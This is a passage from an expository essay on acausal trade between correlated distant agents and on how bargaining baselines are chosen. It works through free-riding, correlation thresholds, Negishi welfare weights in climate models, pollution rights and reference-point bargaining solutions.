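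A party that declines can also benefit from the others' cooperation. Suppose that Ada, in a third region with 10 units, values exactly what Alice values, and that all three regions use a ratio of 1.5 between Bob's weight and the weight on the women's shared aims. Those aims then get 21.6 units, compared with 20 without cooperation. If Alice declines and the other two keep the same ratio, the aims get 22.75, so Alice gains by letting Ada represent her. But if the weight on the shared aims was the sum of Alice's weight and Ada's, removing Alice's half doubles the ratio to 3, and the aims get only 16. Whether Alice has a reason to stay therefore depends on whether weight is assigned to each person or to each set of aims.

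Dropping the refuser is also difficult in practice, because the others have to know whom to drop. Oesterheld argues that parties can safely leave out agents who never cooperate in this way, because everyone who does cooperate knows that the exclusion will not affect them. That works for whole classes of agents, if others can identify them, but it doesn't help Bob with an Alice who reasons much as he does and then declines.

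### Free-riding

Suppose the compromise uses r = 2. The payoffs, with Alice's first, then depend on who carries it out:

| | Bob carries it out | Bob declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice carries it out** | (11, 4) | (8, 5.16) |
| **Alice declines** | (13, 2) | (10, 3.16) |

Each party does better by declining, whatever the other does: Alice gets 2 more and Bob gets 1.16 more. Free-riding means declining while the others carry on, and Alice gets 13 if she does this.

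Under causal decision theory, an agent compares the effects of its actions. Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's region, so she should treat his behavior as fixed, and she gains 2 by declining however likely he is to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, she compares the payoffs she should expect given each choice, and her own choice is evidence about what someone who thinks like her will do. If she is certain that Bob will choose as she does, she expects 11 from carrying out the compromise and 10 from declining. But if she thinks he will probably carry it out even if she declines, she should free-ride under evidential decision theory as well.

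Oesterheld argues that a party who takes the correlation seriously cannot cheat. In ordinary cooperation, a party can benefit from looking helpful without being helpful, because its partners respond to what they see. Distant parties cannot see its actions. If it does slightly less than its share or looks for loopholes, it gets evidence that the others are doing the same.

The compromise can still be worthwhile if some agents elsewhere free-ride, because agents who never cooperate act the same way whether or not we cooperate. Oesterheld notes that if our cooperation makes each of a billion other agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should still expect 10 million more cooperators.

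A free rider might hope for a negative correlation, so that its refusal made the others more likely to cooperate. Oesterheld doubts that this is feasible, since the agent would seemingly have to find out what the others decide and then do the opposite. Trying it is bad news for an agent whose decisions already correlate with the others', because they will probably try it too. Negative correlation also has a mathematical limit. If we score cooperation as 1 and refusal as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero in a large population.

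### How much correlation Alice and Bob need

Bob's response may also be uncertain. Suppose each party believes that if it carries out the compromise, the other will too, and that if it declines, the other will decline with probability D and otherwise carry out the compromise.

At weight ratio r, the compromise costs Alice r²/2 units in her own region. If she declines, she saves those units, but with probability D she loses the 5 − r²/2 units that Bob's region would have given her. Carrying it out is at least as good for her if

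D(5 − r²/2) ≥ r²/2, which means r ≤ √(10D/(1 + D)).

Bob gives up √10 − r at home, and by declining he risks losing the r that Alice's region produces for him. He is willing if

Dr ≥ √10 − r, which means r ≥ √10/(1 + D).

| D | Lowest r Bob accepts | Highest r Alice accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 2.03 |
| 0.62 | 1.952 | 1.956 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 1.83 |

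The first row is the earlier range from the participation constraints. As D falls, each party needs better terms, so the range narrows from both ends. It disappears when D drops below (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At that value, only a ratio of about 1.95 remains.

The rules for choosing weights require different amounts of correlation. The Nash ratio of 1.92 works if D is at least about 0.65; below that, Bob declines. The equal-gains ratio of 2.03 requires a D of at least 0.70. The ROSE ratio of 2.11 gives Bob the most of the three and requires a D of at least 0.80, because Alice declines below that. A compromise that looks fair when measured from the no-cooperation point may therefore still give one party a reason to abandon it.

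The assumption that a cooperator's partner is certain to cooperate does not matter. In the appendix *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, Buhler (2022) studies two players whose choices are linked with some probability. Linked players choose alike; otherwise, the partner cooperates with some other probability, whatever the first player does.

In a prisoner's dilemma where both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 4 while a lone cooperator gets 0, a player should cooperate if the probability of a link is above 1/3, however an unlinked partner behaves. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on how an unlinked partner behaves. This is because only the first game has additively separable payoffs, meaning that a partner's cooperation adds the same amount to a player's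 payoff whether or not the player cooperates.

Because Alice and Bob's game is separable, D can stand for how much more likely one party is to carry out the compromise if the other does. D is easy to overestimate. Oesterheld considers two agents who are each 80% likely to do whatever the other does. Each agent's chance of cooperating is then 80% if the other cooperates and 20% if not, so D is 0.6. Oesterheld calculates that for cooperation to be worthwhile, each must be able to do the other 5/3 as much good as it gives up. For Alice and Bob, a D of 0.6 is slightly too low, so no common weight ratio gives both of them a reason to cooperate.

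### Smaller trades

They can still trade on a smaller scale if they use different ratios. Suppose D is 0.5, Alice works with r = 1, and Bob works with r = 2.8. Alice then spends half a unit to give Bob 1. Bob produces 2.8 for himself instead of 3.16, which frees 1.08 units for Alice. Each discounts the other's help by half, so Alice gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.54, and Bob gives up 0.36 for an expected 0.5. Both should therefore carry out the trade. The outcome is (10.58, 3.8).

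This is better for both than no cooperation, but it isn't Pareto-optimal. If both regions used r = 1.9, Bob would still get 3.8 and Alice would get 11.39. But at D = 0.5, Alice would give up 1.81 for an expected 1.60 and Bob 1.26 for an expected 0.95, so both would decline. Parties who will carry out the plan can avoid waste by all using the same weights, but when correlation is weak, the efficient plan requires each party to give up more than its evidence justifies.

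Alice and Bob can make some trade of this kind at any D above zero, because Alice loses almost nothing by giving Bob the first bit of help. But the gains shrink very quickly as D falls. The most Bob can give up without ending up worse off is about 0.70 at D = 0.5 and about 0.006 at D = 0.1.

### When the parties disagree about their influence

Alice and Bob need not have the same D. Alice's belief sets only the upper limit on r, and Bob's sets only the lower limit. If Alice puts D at 0.5 and Bob at 1, the range is 1.58 to 1.83, which favors Alice. If their beliefs are reversed, the range is 2.11 to 2.24, which favors Bob. The party with less faith in its own influence needs better terms, but this leads to a deal only if the other party knows about the doubt. Finnveden's model assumes common knowledge of such beliefs, but parties without contact would have to guess them.

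Finnveden derives a general condition for cases where at least one party can scale its help up or down at a constant rate. A deal exists if the product of both parties' leverages and both parties' perceived influences is greater than 1. A party's leverage is the good it can do per unit of its own sacrifice, and its perceived influence is how much more likely it thinks the other is to follow the deal if it does so itself. For example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice, so their leverages are 5 and 1. If each thinks that following the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, the product is 5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Alice then needs a transfer of more than $2, and Bob won't pay more than $2.50. At $2.33, each expects to gain about $0.17. With perfect correlation, any transfer between $1 and $5 would work.

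In a large universe, each party also has to consider the others who share its values. Finnveden imagines some agents that value only paperclips and others that value only staples. The paperclip agents can make six staples with the resources they need for one paperclip, while the staple agents need the same resources for either. Suppose that each agent's choice to cooperate raises the other kind's cooperation by only 10 percentage points. With one agent of each kind, multiplying the sixfold advantage by the two increases gives 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is less than 1, so no deal is possible.

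Now suppose there are huge numbers of both kinds, and each agent's choice raises its own kind's cooperation by 20 points. As in Treutlein's model, the main cost of cooperating then comes from others with the same values, but here they become only 20 points more likely to make the sacrifice. The condition becomes

(influence across kinds)² / (influence within kinds)² × leverages > 1,

or in this case 0.01/0.04 × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible. (If the two kinds perceive different influences, each square becomes a product of two numbers.)

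The numbers of paperclip and staple agents cancel out because a deal can be lopsided enough to compensate the more common kind. The result does depend on each kind's influence on itself. If that influence were 30 points instead of 20, the result would be 0.67 and the deal would fail. The behavior of unlinked partners, by contrast, dropped out of Buhler's calculation.

Lopsided influence also changes whom an agent should help. In Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023), three agents can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Agent 1 thinks that following a rule makes agent 2 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, but has no influence on agent 3. Agent 2 has the same influence on agent 3, and agent 3 on agent 1. Agent 1 should help agent 3, because following the rule "help whoever can influence you" makes agent 2 more likely to follow it too, and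 agent 2 would then help agent 1. Each agent expects to gain $0.50 by following the rule. If agent 1 declines to help agent 3, agent 2 becomes less likely to help agent 1.

Such beliefs need not involve a mistake. Suppose agents in a circle each see whether the neighbor on their right has already sent money. Each agent then learns little more about that neighbor from their own choice, but a lot about the neighbor on their left, who hasn't chosen yet.

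### What evidence would settle D

We can estimate D for agents within reach. We could have many pairs of people who reason alike play games like Alice and Bob's without contact, and count how often their choices match. Two computer programs could inspect each other's code for shared parts. But some evidence removes the influence it was supposed to measure. For example, if Alice learned what Bob had done, her own choice would no longer tell her anything about it.

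Evidence about similarity doesn't have this drawback, and Finnveden argues that agents should pay for it if it is cheap and could change their decision. In the game with three agents, suppose each influence is either total or absent, with equal probability, and that finding out whether one is present costs $0.10. If agent 1 helps only when it learns that it can influence agent 2, agent 2 will probably apply the corresponding test and help only half as often. Agent 1's expected gain then falls from $0.50 to $0.25 before the fee. Agent 1 should instead find out whether agent 3 can influence it. If all three help only those who can influence them, each avoids paying for help that brings nothing back, and agent 1 expects $0.90 after the fee.

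No such test is available to Alice. She cannot observe Bob, inspect how he reasons, or learn any of his past decisions. Even a report from his region would give her only half of what she needs, because D compares what he does if she cooperates with what he does if she declines, and she will do only one of these. At r = 2, she should cooperate if D is 0.7 and decline if it is 0.6.

That leaves general arguments about which agents are likely to decide alike. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Buhler thinks these conditions are so fragile that the same person might decide differently on another day, or after hearing the same fact from someone else. If so, the agents most likely to meet all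 three are near-copies, which would support DiGiovanni's worry about correlation. Buhler doubts that anyone will ever find solid evidence to the contrary, but a note added to the essay says it may not reflect Buhler's current views.

Oesterheld replies to this kind of worry that a decision theory is compatible with almost any set of values. Oesterheld's example is the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but have very different values. This shows that people can agree about decision theory without sharing values, but it is much weaker evidence of how strongly their decisions correlate, which the paperclip and staple agents need to know. With a leverage of 6, the agents' deal requires each agent's influence on the other kind to be at least about 41% of its influence on its own kind. Yudkowsky and Tomasik come from the same small community,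 so their example cannot show whether distant strangers reach that figure.

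## Is the baseline a fact or a choice?

There is a fact about how Bob would respond if Alice declined, even though Alice can't find it out. The disagreement point also depends on which of the five views one takes, even when they all start from the same facts about what each party owns and can do. Climate economists have faced this problem in models that add up the welfare of world regions. Each region has to be given a weight, and the usual weights depend on a view of what each region is entitled to keep.

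### Negishi weights

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. One of the best known, RICE, divides the world into 12 regions and is used to find the emission cuts that maximize a weighted sum of their utilities over time. Utility rises with consumption per person, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If all regions have equal weights, a dollar does more good in a poor region than in a rich one, so the best plan moves income from rich to poor until consumption per person is equal.

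Suppose two regions, North and South, have the same population. Consumption per person is 100 in the North and 20 in the South, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. One more unit adds about 1/100 to a Northerner's utility and 1/20 to a Southerner's. With equal weights, the best plan moves 40 units per person from North to South, leaving 60 in each region. With a weight of 5 on the North and 1 on the South, an extra unit adds the same amount to the weighted sum in either region, so no transfer raises the sum.

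Those are Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that maximizing a suitably weighted sum of utilities finds the outcome of competitive markets. Each region's weight is the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption:

αᵢ = 1/u′(xᵢ).

Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how climate modelers compute them:

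1. Run the model without weights and without any trade or transfers between regions.
2. For each region and period, calculate how much utility one more dollar would add, and take the inverse as the weight.
3. Run the model again with these weights fixed.

Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, repeats the calculation until the weights match the consumption levels they produce. The modelers pick the outcome that needs no transfers and then find weights for it. The weights in the Nash solution, which are the inverse of the parties' gains, also follow from an outcome picked on other grounds.

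### Why modelers use them, and Stanton's objection

Apart from Negishi's theorem, modelers had two practical reasons for using the weights. They thought large transfers between regions were politically unrealistic, and they wanted a single global carbon price, so that emissions would be cut wherever doing so is cheapest. One group that Stanton quotes worried that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment."

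*Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance* (Lang, 2024) traces how William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, who developed RICE, arrived at their version of the Negishi weights in 1996. Negishi's own weights stay fixed over time, and with them the model still recommended unrealistically large transfers. Limits on international borrowing stopped the transfers, but the carbon price then differed between regions. Nordhaus and Yang finally recalculated the weights for every period so that the model would have one carbon price across regions and no transfers.

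Stanton objects that this freezes the current distribution of income and makes human welfare count for more in richer regions. The weighting is also inconsistent, because the same models treat a dollar as worth more to people today than to their richer descendants, but they don't treat it as worth more to a poor region than to a rich one. Most users of the models have never heard of the weights, partly because modelers describe them in technical terms, such as equalizing the "shadow price of capital." Users may therefore mistake the result for the best policy for the world, when it is best only if nobody can redistribute income.

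Nordhaus has answered that if the distribution of income is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling normative force. This reasonably defends the weights as a way to simulate markets, but it does not justify recommending the resulting carbon price.

Negishi weights combine ethical principles with real-world limits. Lang proposes separating them, so that ethical principles determine the weights and real-world limits determine which outcomes count as feasible. If large transfers are impossible, a modeler can rule them out and still weight everyone equally. Participation constraints could also be included among the limits, but modelers would then have to decide what a region gets if it refuses to participate.

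### What the weights do to carbon prices

The simulations in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* show how much the weights matter when transfers are impossible. The best carbon price for 2025 is $25 per ton of CO₂ with Negishi weights, and $29 with equal weights and a single world price. If prices can differ between regions, equal weights give the prices in the first column below. The second column shows the single world price that would be best for each region alone.

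| Region | Regional price under equal weights | World price the region would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $338 | $30 |
| European Union | $199 | $63 |
| Russia | $78 | $7 |
| China | $32 | $13 |
| India | $10 | $29 |
| Africa | $5 | $64 |

Equal weights put the highest carbon prices on rich regions because a dollar spent there on cutting emissions reduces utility less than in poor regions. Total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights, and peak warming is 2.6°C instead of 3.0°C. Rich regions are better off under Negishi weights and poor regions under equal weights.

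Africa's Negishi weight is about 1/70 of the United States', and this accounts for most of the gap between $25 and $29. Africa would prefer a high world price because it suffers the most climate damage relative to its economy. When Lang gives Africa zero weight and all other regions equal weights, the price path is nearly the same as with Negishi weights.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is the wealth-weighted average of the regions' preferred prices, and the equal-weights price is roughly the population-weighted average. Lang compares these to "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote."

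The choice of weights has only a modest effect on a single world price. Switching from Negishi weights to equal weights raises it from $25 to $29, whereas reducing the rate at which the model discounts future utility from 1.5% to 0.1% a year raises the Negishi price from $25 to $100. The weights have a much larger effect on who pays. The price also depends on what is assumed about transfers. In Lang's 2024 paper, the equal-weights world price rises from $29 to $54 if rich countries spend $100 billion a year, and more later, on cutting emissions in poor ones. All these figures come from one model, and other models may give different ones.

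### Who has the right to pollute

Neither set of weights depends on what a region would get without an agreement. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) connects the weights to property rights, which range from a right to pollute to a right to no pollution. According to the Coase theorem, a polluter and a victim who can bargain freely reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. The rights still determine who pays whom (*Applications of the Coase Theorem*, 2020).

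The North-South example shows how rights can lead to weights. Suppose the North's emissions cost the South 8. The North can halve this damage at a cost of 2, or eliminate it at a cost of 8. Halving it is efficient, because beyond that point each unit of damage avoided costs the North more than one unit. After the cut, the two regions have 114 units in total, compared with 112 if the North does nothing or eliminates the damage entirely.

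If the North has a right to pollute, the South pays for the cut. If the South has a right to no pollution, the North pays for the cut and compensates the South for the remaining damage. Under Negishi weights there are no transfers, so the North bears the cost of the cut and the South bears the remaining damage. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of the weights that support each outcome equals the ratio of the North's and South's consumption levels in that outcome.

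| Rule | North | South | North's weight divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to pollute | 100 | 14 | 7.1 |
| Negishi weights | 98 | 16 | 6.1 |
| Right to no pollution | 94 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Equal weights, transfers allowed | 57 | 57 | 1 |

Lang and colleagues call the weights for the first and third cases beneficiary-pays and polluter-pays weights, and describe Negishi weights as an implicit mixture of property rights. Negishi weights separate climate change from global inequality, but Lang and colleagues show that this separation does not determine a unique efficient outcome, because climate change and climate policy also redistribute income. In the example, the first three rules all leave the original gap between 100 and 20 alone and call for the same cut in emissions. They differ only in who bears the 6 units of cost.

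The weights that satisfy a participation constraint depend on who holds the pollution rights. If the North may pollute, the disagreement point is (100, 12), and both regions accept weight ratios from 7.1 to 8.5. If it may not, it has to eliminate the damage when talks fail, so the disagreement point is (92, 20), and both accept ratios from 4.2 to 4.7. The Negishi ratio of 6.1 lies between the two ranges, so the North would reject the Negishi outcome if it had a right to pollute, and the South would reject it if the South had a right to be free of pollution.

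Diplomats already argue over such payments. Lang and colleagues use their two new sets of weights to define climate mitigation finance, which pays for emission cuts, and Loss and Damage payments, which compensate for harm. They also show that a country's characteristics affect which rights it prefers.

*Climate rights and economic modeling* (2001) compared similar rights across generations. In its model, short-term welfare is much higher if polluters may emit freely, but stabilizing the climate also brings substantial benefits. Future people can't negotiate or refuse a deal, so facts about what they would accept can't determine their baseline.

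### Reference points derived from the problem

The choice of baseline is contentious, so it would help to derive it from the bargaining problem itself. In *Individual rationality and bargaining*, Diskin and Felsenthal (2007) propose replacing Nash's disagreement point with a new reference point, which requires changing two of Nash's axioms. They argue that it is irrational for a party to accept less than the minimum it could get in any Pareto-optimal agreement, or less than it could get by acting unilaterally. In *The Bargaining Problem Revisited*, Felsenthal and Diskin (1982) argued from bargaining experiments that people sometimes base their strategies on a "minimum utility point" of this kind.

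The rule offers some protection against threats. In the game where player 2 could harm player 1, the threat point was (−3, 2). Player 1's reference payoff rises from −3 to 2, because no Pareto-optimal outcome gives player 1 less than 2. Player 2's reference payoff is 3, which it can guarantee itself. The Nash solution from (2, 3) is (4, 4), the same as without the threat.

The worst Pareto-optimal agreement for Bob gives him 0, so only the test of unilateral action protects him. That test guarantees him only his maximin payoff, which falls if Alice gains a way to harm him.

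The result of the unilateral action test also depends on rights. If every division of the 114 units counts as a possible agreement, the least the North or the South could get is 0. By acting unilaterally, the North gets 100 if it may pollute and 92 if it may not.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, does without a given disagreement point altogether. The motivating case is two roommates in the only available apartment in town. If they can't agree on house rules, they still have to live together somehow, and nothing in the problem specifies how. Vartiainen therefore chooses two feasible outcomes at once, a solution s and a reference point r, so as to maximize

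(s₁ − r₁)(s₂ − r₂),

where s is at least as good as r for both parties. The solution s is then the Nash solution with r as the disagreement point. Vartiainen shows that this is the only method that meets extended versions of Nash's four axioms.

If Alice and Bob can waste resources, the reference point is (0, 0), where they waste everything. The solution is then (10, 4.47), with a weight ratio r of 2.24. Alice gets exactly what she would have had alone, and Bob gets the whole benefit of cooperating.

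Now suppose they swap regions, so that Alice controls 5 units and Bob controls 10. Together they can still reach the same outcomes, so the method again gives (10, 4.47). But alone, Alice would now get 5 and Bob 4.47, so this time Alice gets the whole benefit of cooperating. If Alice had also owned one of the units in Bob's region in the original case, she would have done better to refuse.

Vartiainen's method takes account of what the parties can achieve together but not of who controls what. Treutlein similarly criticizes anonymity, a common fairness condition for bargaining solutions, for ignoring what each party can produce with its own resources. If North and South valued money linearly and could divide the 114 units in any way, Vartiainen's method would give them 57 each, the redistribution that Negishi weights prevent.

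The method also takes into account harm that nobody has threatened. If Alice can spend a unit to lower Bob's utility by 1, the reference point falls to (0, −1) and the solution moves to (10.69, 4.15), which favors Alice.

Vartiainen's axioms are also a choice. Without the symmetry axiom, the rest allow any split of bargaining strength, and without independence of irrelevant alternatives, they also allow a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. L'haridon and Navarro (2025), in *Nash solutions for bargaining problems with a reference point*, keep the reference point separate from the disagreement point and get a different solution from each of two notions of symmetry.

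Both derivations therefore replace a direct choice of baseline with a choice of principles. This is still useful because people can judge a principle before they know whom it favors, and because it limits opportunism. Peitler and Schlag warn of a similar problem in scaling utilities, where a planner free to pick the set of relevant outcomes could justify nearly any decision.

### Regions and distant strangers

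Rights matter in acausal trade too. Suppose Alice enjoys something in her region that Bob hates, which adds 1 to her utility and takes 2 from his. She would do it whether or not anyone bargained with her, so it isn't a threat. The no-cooperation point is then (11, 1.16), and the admissible weight ratios run from 0.58 to 2. If Bob were entitled to a world without it, the baseline would be (10, 3.16), and the ratios would run from 1.58 to 2.24. Using the no-cooperation point as the baseline therefore gives everyone a right to do things that harm others, as long as they do them for their own enjoyment.

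This baseline has an advantage for distant strangers that it lacks in climate policy. Countries can write a right to clean air into a treaty and penalize violators, which changes what a polluter gets by refusing. Nobody can enforce such a right in Alice's region, so she would respect it only if she expected parties like Bob to reason from the same baseline.

Regions can also settle a disagreement about the baseline by observing each other's incomes and emissions, making payments, and renegotiating terms that turn out badly. Alice and Bob must each pick a baseline alone, and neither will learn what the other picked. Economists developed their bargaining theory for parties like the regions, and Treutlein can only hope that it gives similar results without contact.

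Alice and Bob may not need to pick the same baseline. Any weight ratio from 1.58 to 2 lies in both their ranges, so both gain whichever baseline is right. The ranges overlap because Alice and Bob have much more to trade than this one activity. North and South, who have only the pollution to bargain over, have no overlap and would have to settle who holds the right.
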